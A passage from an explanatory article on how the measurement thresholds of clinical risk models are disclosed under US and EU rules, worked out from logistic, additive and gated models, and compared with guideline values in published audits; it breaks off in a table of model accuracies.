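The screen that clinicians see does show physical units. For an example patient with a score of 92, it lists a systolic blood pressure of 77 mmHg and a temperature of 39.92 °C among the values increasing the risk, and a creatinine of 0.85 mg/dL and a white blood cell count of 11.5 × 10⁹/L among those decreasing it. The software sorts the values with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the difference between the patient's score and the average score.

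That white cell count is slightly above what many laboratories consider normal, but it may still lower the score because the average comes from patients with suspected sepsis, whose counts tend to be high. The example screen shows the patient's values in physical units but not the model's thresholds, so a clinician can't tell from it at what count the effect would reverse.

The FDA attached "special controls" to the authorization, which are conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet. Several bear on what a buyer or user can learn about the model:

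- The labeling must describe the development data, the validation results, and any groups of patients for whom the device may work less well.
- It must also give a detailed description of the inputs and outputs and of how to interpret the outputs.
- The manufacturer must test how errors in the inputs and missing inputs affect the result.
- It must test that any output presented as a risk score is monotonic, which presumably means that a higher score goes with a higher risk.
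- It must monitor the device's performance after sale and have procedures for telling users about it.

The controls do not require disclosure of measurement thresholds or conditional thresholds. Instructions on "how to interpret outputs" could include some of these thresholds, but for ImmunoScore the score ranges and categories were enough.

The tests of input errors come closest to a threshold audit. Prenosis altered the inputs of every patient in the validation study 1,000 times, within limits that included 15.6 mmHg for systolic blood pressure, 15% for lactate and 10% for creatinine. The scores barely changed, with an agreement of about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is evidence that ordinary measurement errors won't distort the score much, but the results are averages over all patients, so they can't be used to locate any threshold.

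The same kind of simulation could find the blood pressure at which a given patient moves from "medium" to "high" if it made larger changes to one input at a time. Prenosis could do this with little more than its existing software, so such figures are probably missing more because of what the FDA requests than because they are hard to produce.

Units deserve attention during review, as the same summary shows. The acceptable range for creatinine in the error analysis is 0 to 1,000, and the clinician's screen shows creatinine in mg/dL. If the live system uses the same limits and has no other check, it would accept the mislabeled reading of 168 described earlier.

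Blood tests that measure one substance are simpler. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Device to detect and measure non-microbial analyte(s) in human clinical specimens*, an FDA rule on tests for patients with suspected sepsis, requires the labeling to explain in detail how to interpret results. For a test that reports a concentration, any cutoff in that explanation would naturally be in physical units. When a device combines many measurements, a similar requirement can result in labeling that gives only score thresholds.

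### The American rule on health record software

Separate rules cover predictive tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. They do not include a list of the values at which the tool's advice changes.

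Even this requirement will end on December 28, 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5 and issued in October 2026, removes the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination.

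The first of these reasons, that clinicians seldom looked at the considerable information they had about their predictive tools, suggests that they are unlikely to look up a table of thresholds during a shift. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety staff. The same staff would carry out a threshold audit.

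ONC's third reason does not cover the many decision support tools inside health records that are outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the rule against discrimination will be the only federal requirement left for those tools. The essay recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A hospital that wants measurement thresholds could add them to the same contract, as it would have had to under the old rule.

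### The European Union

The EU has no exemption for software whose advice a clinician can review. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, includes "prediction" and "prognosis" among the medical purposes that make a product a device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale, even if its formula is published.

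The regulation requires devices with a measuring function to express their measurements in the EU's legal units, which allow mmHg for blood pressure. This rule applies only to what a device measures, so it covers a blood pressure monitor's reading but not the pressure at which a risk model changes its advice. The companion regulation on laboratory tests lists a test's cutoff among the performance characteristics that a manufacturer may have to establish. As with the American rules, the cutoff would be in physical units for a test of one substance and on a score scale for a test that combines several.

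The 2024 AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. As adopted, these include AI systems that are medical devices and need an independent assessment, so many clinical risk models qualify. A points score whose rules come entirely from human experts, such as the original SOFA, would not count as AI.

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organization using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and input data and, "where applicable", information that helps explain the output. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people supervising the system be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Thresholds in physical units would be one way to meet both articles, but the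 Act does not mention them, and a developer could choose percentages or a list of influential inputs instead.

Developers must disclose more to assessors and authorities than to hospitals, which have no automatic right to see the technical documentation. That documentation has to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of its different parameters. An assessor could reasonably request thresholds as part of that description.

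These parts of the AI Act do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028. A month later, the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements and leaving similar requirements to be introduced through device law. The binding disclosure rules for a clinical risk model on sale in the EU in December 2026 are therefore still mainly those of the device regulations.

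## How a threshold in physical units is read from a model

Developers rarely have to publish measurement thresholds, so an auditor usually has to work them out from the model. A points table lists its cutoffs. Finding a threshold in a regression formula takes some algebra, and with a neural network the auditor may have to enter data for invented patients and see how the prediction changes.

### Trees, rule lists and points tables

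In a decision tree, the answer to one question, such as whether lactate is above 2 mmol/L, determines the next question. A rule list goes through its questions in a fixed order and stops at the first "yes". Anyone can read the cutoffs in both, but a cutoff only affects the patients who reach it. If a rule list first sends an alert for every patient with a MAP below 60 mmHg and then checks lactate, its lactate cutoff doesn't affect those patients.

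In a points table, the cutoff that matters depends on the patient's other points. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, used a simplified form of the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which helps hospital staff spot patients who are getting worse. It gives points for abnormal blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and a total of 3 or more means high risk. A breathing rate of 15 to 20 per minute earns 1 point, 21 to 29 earns 2, and 30 or more earns 3. The rate at which a fast-breathing patient becomes high-risk therefore varies:

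| Points from other measurements | Breathing rate that makes the patient high-risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 per minute |
| 1 | 21 per minute |
| 2 | 15 per minute |
| 3 or more | Any rate |

The score prints all three cutoffs, but none of them is the threshold for every patient.

Some written cutoffs also need converting. The checklists of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues can include rules about the ratio of two measurements, a change over time, or the number of standard deviations from the average. To convert a cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations above average to mg/dL, a reader needs to know the average and the standard deviation. Their cystic fibrosis checklist gives a point if FEV₁ has fallen at least 15% from the patient's best in five years, so the FEV₁ that earns this point varies by patient.

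### Logistic regression and the conditional threshold

A logistic regression contains no cutoffs. They appear only when someone sets a risk threshold *t*. With logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for the log-odds, the general formula is:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ

The advice changes where *p* equals *t*. Putting *t* in place of *p* and solving for one input, *x*ⱼ, gives that input's conditional threshold:

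*x*ⱼ = (logit(*t*) − β₀ − sum of the other terms) / βⱼ

The numerator is in log-odds and the lactate coefficient is in log-odds per mmol/L, so dividing them gives a threshold in mmol/L, with no conversion needed.

As an example, take another invented model that sends an alert when the risk of death reaches 20%:

logit(*p*) = −3 + 0.5 × lactate − 0.04 × (MAP − 65) + 0.03 × (age − 60)

The log-odds at 20% are ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39. For a 60-year-old with a MAP of 65 mmHg, the last two terms are zero, so the lactate threshold is (−1.39 + 3) / 0.5 = 3.2 mmol/L. Other patients have different thresholds:

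| Age | MAP | Lactate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 mmHg | 3.2 mmol/L |
| 80 | 65 mmHg | 2.0 mmol/L |
| 60 | 85 mmHg | 4.8 mmol/L |
| 90 | 45 mmHg | None (alert at any lactate) |

In the last row the formula gives −0.2 mmol/L, which is impossible. This patient is already past the risk threshold because of age and blood pressure, so no lactate result could stop the alert.

The combinations of lactate, MAP and age that give a risk of exactly 20% form a surface, and the model alerts on one side of it but not the other. The surface is flat here, so each extra year of age always lowers the lactate threshold by 0.06 mmol/L, and each extra mmHg of MAP raises it by 0.08 mmol/L. If the model also multiplied two inputs together, such as lactate and age, the surface would be curved and these rates would vary between patients.

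In any model that combines several inputs, the cutoff for one input depends on the values of the others, so it should be reported with those values. In this model, a lactate threshold of 3.2 mmol/L is correct at age 60 and a MAP of 65 mmHg but wrong for most patients. An auditor could also calculate the conditional threshold for every patient in a real dataset and report the median and range.

The lactate threshold also depends on the risk threshold. If the hospital lowered the risk threshold from 20% to 10%, the first patient's lactate threshold would drop from 3.2 to 1.6 mmol/L, with no change to the model. Auditors therefore need the risk threshold as well as the formula, and a developer who publishes only the formula hasn't given them enough information.

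### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weighted input with a curve:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each curve shows how much one measurement raises or lowers the log-odds, and its horizontal axis is in that measurement's own units. The explainable boosting machine, the additive model that Deng and colleagues compared with their own method, builds its curves from many small decision trees, so the curves rise and fall in steps. A jump at 4 mmol/L on the lactate curve gives clinicians a specific value to examine and discuss.

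The advice depends on the total, so a jump in one curve is not enough to establish a threshold. The auditor must work out how much lactate has to contribute for a given patient to reach the risk threshold, then find the lactate value at which the curve reaches that height. Suppose the lactate curve is at 0 below 2 mmol/L, at 0.4 from 2 to 4, and at 1.5 from 4 upward. A patient who needs another 0.3 crosses the risk threshold at 2 mmol/L. Patients who need more than 0.4 but no more than 1.5 cross it at 4, and a patient who needs 2.0 doesn't cross it at any lactate value.

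A large jump in a curve can thus give many different patients the same conditional threshold, so a single cutoff summarizes such a curve fairly well. If the curve rises smoothly, any cutoff depends on the patient, as it does with the straight lines of logistic regression. A curve can also cross the required height twice. For example, a temperature curve that is high at both ends would give one threshold for fever and another for hypothermia.

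Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues object that clinicians need look-up tables to use such curves by hand. This matters at the bedside, but an auditor with a computer can get the conditional thresholds directly from the curves.

### Formulas with built-in gates

The search program of Deng and colleagues can build its formulas with an ingredient called a logistic gate:

σ(*a*(*x* − *b*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*x* − *b*)))

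The gate is close to 0 when the measurement *x* is far below *b*, exactly 0.5 at *b*, and close to 1 far above it. The parameter *b* is the gate's location and *a* is its steepness. The gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as *x* increases by about 4.4 / *a*, so a gate with a large *a* works almost like a switch.

The program searches with standardized measurements, meaning that it expresses each value as a number of standard deviations (SD) above or below the mean. Afterwards it converts the location back into physical units:

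*b*_raw = mean + SD × *b*_z

If the patients in the training data had a mean MAP of 78 mmHg with an SD of 14, a gate at *b*_z = −0.58 would correspond to 78 − 0.58 × 14, or about 70 mmHg. The mean and SD have to come from the training data because the model uses them to scale its inputs. An auditor who used another hospital's mean, say 84 mmHg, would report a threshold of about 76 mmHg for the same model.

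Most machine learning programs adjust a parameter by following the gradient, the slope of the model's error as the parameter changes. This works badly for *b*. Suppose no patient in the data has a lactate between 3.1 and 3.4 mmol/L. With a steep gate, moving *b* from 3.2 to 3.3 leaves every patient on the same side of the threshold, so the error barely changes and the slope is close to zero. The error then changes abruptly when *b* passes a patient's value.

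Deng and colleagues' program therefore uses trial steps. With the rest of the formula fixed, it shifts *b* by a random amount, typically about a quarter of an SD, and tests the result by cross-validation, fitting on part of the training data and measuring the error on the rest. It keeps the new value only if the error falls. In alternate steps it does the same for *a*, multiplying it by 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 3. It stops after 150 steps, or earlier if the error hasn't fallen for a while. Brush, which Aldeia and colleagues built for a similar purpose, also sets cutoffs without gradients. It tries the candidate values and keeps the one that makes the outcomes within each side most alike.

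The value of *b* is easy to read but can give the wrong impression in several ways:

- The gate may be too gradual to be a threshold. One formula for intensive care patients has a gate at 12.3 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness from 3 to 15. Its steepness is only 1.3, so it takes more than 3 SD to go from 0.1 to 0.9, and little changes at 12.3 itself. A blood pressure gate in another formula has a steepness of about 16 and makes the same change within 0.3 SD.
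- The gate may do nothing. One formula contains a creatinine gate, but the arithmetic around it makes its effect negligible.
- The location may be arbitrary. Gates on yes-or-no inputs came out as "mechanical ventilation above 0.59" and "vasopressor use above 0.40". When the only possible values are 0 and 1, moving the gate between them doesn't change who is on which side.
- The gate may apply to a mixture. One gate acts on a weighted sum of heart rate and creatinine, which has no single unit. An auditor can still state a creatinine threshold for a given heart rate.

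A gate's location can also change when the program runs again on the same data with a different random start. Over ten runs, the middle half of the MAP gates lay between 69.1 and 70.0 mmHg, but the middle half of the lactate gates ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 mmol/L. An audit of one run could therefore have reported a lactate threshold that marks either an early warning or severe illness. Deng and colleagues add that a gate may appear in only some of the runs, so its location should be reported with the number of runs in which it appeared.

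Even a sharp and stable gate is only one term in a formula, so whether the advice changes at its threshold depends on the person's other values. For survey participants, the predicted metabolic score is roughly 1, plus triglycerides in SD from the mean, plus a gate at a systolic blood pressure of 126 mmHg, plus a gate at a fasting glucose of 98 mg/dL. Suppose a score of 2 or more counts as high risk. A person whose triglycerides are half an SD above average is high-risk after passing either gate. Someone half an SD below average has to pass both, and someone well over one SD above average is high-risk without passing any.

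### One cutoff per measurement

A simpler method turns every measurement into a yes-or-no answer before building the model. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) tried every observed value of each measurement as a possible cutoff. For each cutoff, they counted the patients with and without the disease on either side and used a chi-square test to measure how far the counts were from what chance would produce. They kept the cutoff with the strongest result.

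In a standard diabetes dataset, the method chose 127 mg/dL for glucose. In their worked example, 282 of 767 people were above this value. If glucose had nothing to do with diabetes, about 98 of the 282 would have had the disease, but in fact 173 did. (The guideline value of 126 mg/dL is for fasting glucose, whereas this dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, so the two figures are not comparable.)

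The model then combines the answers with naive Bayes, which starts from the overall odds of disease and multiplies them by one factor for each answer. A clinician can do this with a printed table and a calculator. In the worked example, a patient with a glucose of 171 mg/dL has a 97% probability of diabetes. If the patient's glucose were 100 mg/dL instead, the probability would fall to about 83%, and the model would still classify the patient as diabetic. Crossing 127 mg/dL multiplies the odds by about 6.5, which changes the classification only if the other answers leave some doubt.

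The cutoffs are also imprecise. When Garcia and colleagues recalculated them on random resamples of the data, the 95% interval was 112 to 159 mg/dL for the glucose cutoff and 60 to 96 mmHg for the blood pressure cutoff of 68 mmHg. They also tested nine other ways of choosing cutoffs, including using the median. On the diabetes data, all of them gave an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.80, and none was significantly better or worse than the chi-square method. If very different cutoffs predict about equally well, the data give little reason to prefer one exact value.

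The cutoff for skin thickness is 23 mm in the summary table and 31 mm in the worked example, probably because the two calculations treated missing measurements differently. The patient in the example has a value of 24 mm, between the two cutoffs. The choice of cutoff makes no practical difference for this patient, whose probability of diabetes is about 98% even without skin thickness, but it could for a borderline patient.

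Choosing each cutoff separately leaves the other measurements out of account, so the glucose cutoff is the best single split for the whole group and may not suit older or heavier patients. Splitting a measurement in two also discards information, which can reduce accuracy.

### Testing a black box one input at a time

An auditor who can't see a model's formula may still be able to run it. To find a conditional threshold, the auditor enters a patient's data, then changes the lactate value until the alert appears, keeping the other inputs fixed. Halving the search range with each prediction locates a threshold between 0 and 16 mmol/L to within 0.1 mmol/L in eight predictions.

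The halving shortcut assumes that the alert switches on once and stays on. If the risk rises, falls and rises again, halving finds only one of the crossings, so checking the whole range in small steps is safer. The invented patients should also be plausible. A lactate of 12 mmol/L with otherwise normal results may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's prediction may be meaningless.

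In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well language models can do this kind of audit. They planted relationships in data on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, then trained neural networks on the data. One relationship was a bend, in which a made-up laboratory value had no effect up to 6 and each unit above 6 added 0.9 to the log-odds of death. Another was an interaction, in which the risk rose only if two values were both high. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to explain what each network computed.

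GPT-6 Astra, given a tool for running calculations, found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, in networks with up to 38,401 weights (the numbers a network learns in training). It reported no relationship in 21 runs on networks without a planted one. It did just as well when the tool gave only the network's predictions and not its weights. This is encouraging for auditors, because a company may let a hospital run a model without revealing how it works.

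Without the tool, GPT-6 Astra was unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights. It often calculated the slope at one midpoint, a 60-year-old with laboratory values of 5, and extended it in a straight line. The slope was correct at that point, but the extrapolation produced effects that weren't in the data. A person who tests a model around one "average" patient can make the same mistake, because the slope at 5 gives little information about a bend at 6.

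The success rate of 39 out of 39 measures how often relationships were found, not how precisely thresholds were located. Liu and Yang counted a bend as found if its estimated strength had the right sign and was at least half the true strength. They measured strength by comparing the effect of going from 5 to 9 with the effect of going from 1 to 5. An answer that put the bend at 5 could therefore have counted as fully correct, although in a threshold audit it would be an error of one unit.

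Testing one input at a time can miss a distortion, as another of Liu and Yang's networks shows. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, to imitate unrecorded deaths. An auditor who varied only the age of a male patient would find nothing unusual at 65, because the distortion appears only when sex and occupation also match. GPT-6 Astra, using the calculation tool, found the group in all six runs. A conventional script can also look for such groups by fitting an additive model to the network's predictions and searching for combinations of characteristics where the two differ.

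### Reading bends in plots

Many studies look for thresholds in plots that summarize a model's behavior, such as partial dependence plots. To draw one for lactate, a program sets every patient's lactate to 1 mmol/L, leaves their other inputs unchanged and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 1.1, 1.2 and so on. The result is a curve of the average prediction against lactate in mmol/L, and researchers often treat the place where it bends as a threshold.

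The averaged curve hides differences between patients. In the logistic regression above, the lactate threshold is 2.0 mmol/L for one patient and 4.8 mmol/L for another. The averaged curve reaches 20% at a single value between these, which may not be any patient's threshold.

SHAP, the method behind the explanations on the Sepsis ImmunoScore screen, compares a patient with the average of a comparison group. A plot of SHAP values therefore usually crosses zero where the measurement stops lowering the prediction and starts raising it. In the logistic regression, the standard SHAP value for lactate in log-odds is 0.5 × (lactate − average lactate). If the average is 2.5 mmol/L, the curve crosses zero at 2.5 for every patient, whatever the hospital's risk threshold. A comparison group with a different average would move the crossing without changing any alerts.

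*Predicting Hungry Bone Syndrome with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Baloi, Sandesc and colleagues, 2026) uses both types of plot. The study included 90 dialysis patients who had surgery on their parathyroid glands, which control blood calcium. Afterward, 41 of them developed hungry bone syndrome, a severe and lasting drop in calcium. The strongest predictor was alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme linked to bone formation, measured in units per liter (U/L).

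The partial dependence curve was nearly flat below about 200 U/L, rose steeply between 250 and 350, and leveled off above 400. Baloi and colleagues reasonably call the steep part an "inflection zone", but it spans 100 U/L, and a single cutoff within it would depend on what risk a surgeon is willing to accept. The SHAP plot also suggested that the risk begins to climb at lower values in patients who have all their parathyroid tissue removed, so the threshold probably depends on the type of operation.

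The partial dependence curve comes from a random forest, the study's main model, while the SHAP values come from a boosted-tree model with different settings from the boosted-tree model in the performance table. Baloi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the SHAP values may not carry over from one model to another. A cutoff read from the SHAP plot may therefore not apply to the model whose accuracy the study reports.

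They also state that a cutoff of 300 U/L had a sensitivity of 100%, which is inconsistent with their own counts. All 26 patients above 300 U/L developed the syndrome, but so did 15 of the 64 at or below it. The sensitivity was therefore 26 of 41, or 63%, and the specificity was 100%. A surgeon who relied on the stated figure might wrongly conclude that patients below 300 U/L were safe.

In this case, a logistic regression using only alkaline phosphatase had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the random forest with 24 inputs. Because the regression has only one input, there are no other values to hold fixed. Each risk threshold therefore corresponds to exactly one value in U/L, so nobody needed to read it from a plot.

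## Comparing a model's thresholds with guideline values

The fullest published comparison of a model's thresholds with guideline values is an August 2026 article by Deng and colleagues, whose program searches for formulas with explicit gates. It covers 13 measurements in three health datasets. Four thresholds were within 10% of the guideline value, and three more were within 20%. The models predicted scores that the researchers had calculated from the same measurements, which limits what the agreement can prove.

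### Results for 13 measurements

Two of the datasets contain intensive care records: MIMIC-IV, from a single center, and eICU, from many American hospitals. The third is NHANES, a national health survey of Americans. In each dataset, the formulas predict a composite score, a single number for how ill a person is or how high their metabolic risk is.

Deng and colleagues ran the program ten times per dataset, each time with a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the search and the split between training and test patients. They took the median location of each measurement's gates and calculated:

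deviation = |model's threshold − guideline value| ÷ guideline value

They colored a deviation of up to 10% green, up to 20% yellow and anything larger red. In the table below, the ranges in parentheses cover the middle half of the results. The last column shows whether a patient who is getting worse would reach the model's threshold before the guideline value ("earlier") or after it ("later").

| Dataset | Measurement | Model's threshold | Guideline value | Deviation | Timing |
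|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Mean arterial pressure, mmHg | 69.9 (69.1–70.0) | 65 | 7.6% | Earlier |
| MIMIC-IV | Creatinine, mg/dL | 1.71 (1.54–4.86) | 1.2 | 42.1% | Later |
| MIMIC-IV | Lactate, mmol/L | 4.72 (2.23–5.31) | 2.0 | 135.9% | Later |
| eICU | Creatinine, mg/dL | 1.32 (0.98–1.67) | 1.5 | 11.7% | Earlier |
| eICU | Breathing rate, per minute | 20.5 | 24 | 14.7% | Earlier |
| eICU | Oxygen saturation, % | 76.0 (75.7–76.6) | 92 | 17.4% | Later |
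| eICU | Glasgow Coma Scale, points | 12.9 | 8 | 61.4% | Earlier |
| eICU | Heart rate, per minute | 79.9 | 100 | 20.1% | Earlier |
| eICU | Lactate, mmol/L | 2.52 (1.07–3.44) | 2.0 | 25.8% | Later |
| NHANES | Body mass index, kg/m² | 27.2 | 25 | 9.0% | Later |
| NHANES | Fasting glucose, mg/dL | 99.0 (98.0–117.5) | 100 | 1.0% | Earlier |
| NHANES | Waist, cm | 92.7 (91.5–93.4) | 88 | 5.4% | Later |
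| NHANES | Triglycerides, mg/dL | 29.9 (24.4–29.9) | 150 | 80.1% | Earlier |

The article gives no range for four of the thresholds, perhaps because too few runs produced them. It also leaves out any measurement that lacks a gate or a guideline value, so measurements for which the program never found a threshold do not count against the program. The article omits systolic blood pressure too, although its example formula for NHANES has a gate at 126 mmHg, close to the American guideline value of 130.

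Deng and colleagues suggest that the larger deviations may be deliberate, with the model using a measurement as an early warning or as an alarm for extreme risk. This is possible for several rows, but they also list the eICU lactate threshold among the early warnings. That threshold is 2.52 mmol/L, so rising lactate reaches it after the guideline value of 2.0.

The audit also covered three smaller datasets, including one on a hydraulic machine. Across all six datasets, 8 of 21 thresholds were within 10% of their reference values and 12 were within 20%.

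### Four thresholds in detail

For four of the measurements, Deng and colleagues checked how well each cutoff works by itself. They called a patient high-risk if the composite score reached a set value, then counted how many high-risk and low-risk patients fell on each side of the two cutoffs. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and 50% is no better than chance.

| Measurement | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
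|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (MIMIC-IV) | Guideline, 2.0 mmol/L | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| | Model, 4.7 mmol/L | 18% | 98% | 58% |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (eICU) | Guideline, 8 | 54% | 73% | 64% |
| | Model, 13 | 71% | 52% | 61% |
| Waist (NHANES) | Guideline, 88 cm | 92% | 57% | 74% |
| | Model, 92.7 cm | 82% | 68% | 75% |
| Triglycerides (NHANES) | Guideline, 150 mg/dL | 29% | 98% | 64% |
| | Model, 30 mg/dL | 99% | 5% | 52% |

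In MIMIC-IV, 61% of patients were high-risk, or 610 in every 1,000. Among 1,000 patients, a lactate cutoff of 2.0 mmol/L would identify 470 of those 610, with 70 false alarms. The model's cutoff of 4.7 mmol/L would identify 110, with 8 false alarms. Deng and colleagues think the formulas use lactate to pick out the most critical patients and other measurements to identify the rest. That could be true of a formula with several inputs, but they didn't test it. A simple test would be to change the cutoff to 2.0, refit the rest of the formula and see whether its predictions get worse.

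The model's threshold on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where lower scores mean less awareness, is near 13, which favors sensitivity over specificity. A score of 8 or below indicates severe impairment, close to coma. An alert at that point would be too late to catch deterioration, so the higher threshold is defensible even though its balanced accuracy is slightly lower.

Replacing the guideline waist circumference of 88 cm with the model's threshold of 92.7 cm raises balanced accuracy by half a percentage point before rounding (74.5% to 75%). Deng and colleagues describe the model's threshold as a small refinement of the guideline value, but without a margin of error, half a point is too little to show that it is any better.

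The triglyceride threshold of 30 mg/dL is the fault described earlier, and it labels 95% of the low-risk people as high-risk. Deng and colleagues call the gate degenerate and suspect that the other metabolic measurements already provide most of the same information, so a useful triglyceride threshold would add little.

In three of the four cases, then, the guideline value separated the high-risk patients from the others better than the model's own threshold did.

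### Problems with percentage deviation

The oxygen saturation threshold of 76% is only 17.4% below the guideline value of 92% and gets a yellow mark, although a saturation of 76% is a medical emergency and an alert at that level would be dangerously late. The eICU heart rate threshold of 79.9 beats per minute deviates by 20.1% and gets a red mark, but an alert at that rate would mostly be a nuisance.

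The percentage deviation depends on where a scale has its zero. If clinicians charted how far oxygen saturation falls short of 100%, the same two values would be 24% and 8%, a deviation of 200%. A hypothetical temperature threshold of 34 °C has a deviation of 10.5% from a reference of 38 °C and is rated yellow. In Fahrenheit, the two temperatures are 93.2 and 100.4, so the deviation is 7.2% and the threshold is rated green.

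The formula also doesn't account for the direction of a deviation. Deng and colleagues write that yellow deviations may often be earlier turning points that are suitable for screening. The breathing rate threshold is an earlier turning point, but the oxygen threshold is a later one.

An auditor could instead report the share of patients who fall between the two cutoffs, since only they would get different advice from a rule based on that measurement alone. The share of patients past a cutoff is:

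share past the cutoff = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

where *p* is the proportion of patients at high risk. The case studies give *p* as 61% for MIMIC-IV, 59% for eICU and 65% for NHANES. For lactate, 54% of patients are past 2.0 mmol/L and 12% are past 4.7, so 42% are in between.

| Measurement | Deviation | Patients between the two cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate (MIMIC-IV) | 136% | 42% |
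| Glasgow Coma Scale (eICU) | 61% | 19% |
| Waist (NHANES) | 5% | 10% |
| Triglycerides (NHANES) | 80% | 78% |

The lactate threshold deviates most from its guideline value, but the triglyceride threshold affects nearly twice as many people. Even the waist threshold, one of the closest matches, would reclassify one person in ten.

### Different guideline values give different verdicts

Deng and colleagues compared creatinine with 1.2 mg/dL in MIMIC-IV and with 1.5 in eICU. Both are values that clinicians use, but the article's main text doesn't explain why two groups of intensive care patients need different ones. Other references were available for some of the other measurements too:

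| Measurement | Model's threshold | Reference used | Another possible reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (MIMIC-IV) | 1.71 mg/dL | 1.2 (42% off) | 1.5, as in eICU (14% off) |
| Creatinine (eICU) | 1.32 mg/dL | 1.5 (12% off) | 1.2, as in MIMIC-IV (10% off) |
| Breathing rate (eICU) | 20.5 per minute | 24 (15% off) | 22, from the Sepsis-3 bedside screen (7% off) |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (eICU) | 12.9 | 8 (61% off) | 13, a cutoff in the original SOFA (1% off) |

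Swapping the two creatinine values moves the MIMIC-IV threshold from red to yellow. The eICU threshold stays yellow, just outside the green band before rounding, but it looks like a late warning against 1.2 mg/dL rather than an early one against 1.5 mg/dL. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* cites a higher creatinine cutoff of 3.5 mg/dL in both SOFA and APACHE II, another intensive care score. Both thresholds would be red against that value.

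If the guideline values were 1.5 mg/dL for creatinine in both datasets, 22 breaths per minute for breathing rate and 13 for the coma scale, six of the 13 thresholds would be within 10% of the guideline value and nine within 20%, without any change to the models. With the values used in the comparison, the counts are four and seven.

Deng and colleagues attribute the waist value of 88 cm to the International Diabetes Federation, whose definition of metabolic syndrome they cite. For people of European origin, that definition uses 94 cm for men and 80 cm for women. The 88 cm figure comes from the older American cholesterol guidelines, which use it for women and 102 cm for men.

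The model's 92.7 cm is therefore 1% below the federation's value for European men and 16% above its value for European women. Comparing it only with 88 cm hides this difference. The threshold could be about right for men but too high for women, which a threshold audit ought to catch.

### Outcomes built from the same measurements

The high-risk labels are based on composite scores, not on later outcomes such as deaths or diagnoses. Deng and colleagues derived these scores from the same measurements that the models receive as inputs, and they describe the scores as sums of several factors. If a score contains a guideline cutoff, a model that predicts the score well will reproduce that cutoff.

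Suppose a health score gives one point for a fasting glucose of 100 mg/dL or more and one point for a shoe size above 43. A good program will find a threshold at size 43 that looks precise and stable, even though it has nothing to do with health.

The article's main text gives no formula for any of the three scores, so it doesn't settle whether they contain guideline cutoffs. There are several signs that the NHANES score does:

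- Researchers usually build a metabolic score by counting criteria, and the label for high risk is a score of 2 or more.
- In the example formula, the blood pressure gate at 126 mmHg and the glucose gate at 98 mg/dL each add one point, close to the diabetes federation's criteria at 130 and 100.
- Only 2% of the low-risk people had triglycerides above 150 mg/dL, as one would expect if passing that value earned a point.

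The intensive care scores are harder to judge. Explainable boosting machines, the additive models described in the previous section, predicted the eICU label with an AUROC of 1.000, which no model achieves for real outcomes. SOFA-2, for example, has an AUROC of 0.79. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect figures probably reflect how they derived the scores. Their code is public, so an auditor could look up the formulas.

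If the guideline cutoffs are built into the scores, the close matches are still a useful test of the program, because they show that it can recover a known cutoff. In that case, the lactate threshold of 4.7 mmol/L is probably a program error rather than an insight about extreme risk. If the cutoffs are not built in, the thresholds show where an invented score changes, which may be far from where patients start to do worse. Both intensive care datasets record deaths in hospital, so the same program could search for thresholds in a real outcome.

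### How accurate the audited models were

Auditing a model's thresholds is worthwhile only if the model predicts well. Deng and colleagues compared their gated formulas with explainable boosting machines and with AutoScore, a program that builds points-based scores from patient data. All the AUROC values below come from searches limited to 30,000 candidate formulas.

| Dataset | Boosting machine | Gated formulas, compared with the boosting machine | Gated formulas, compared with AutoScore | AutoScore |
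|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.927 | 0.864 |
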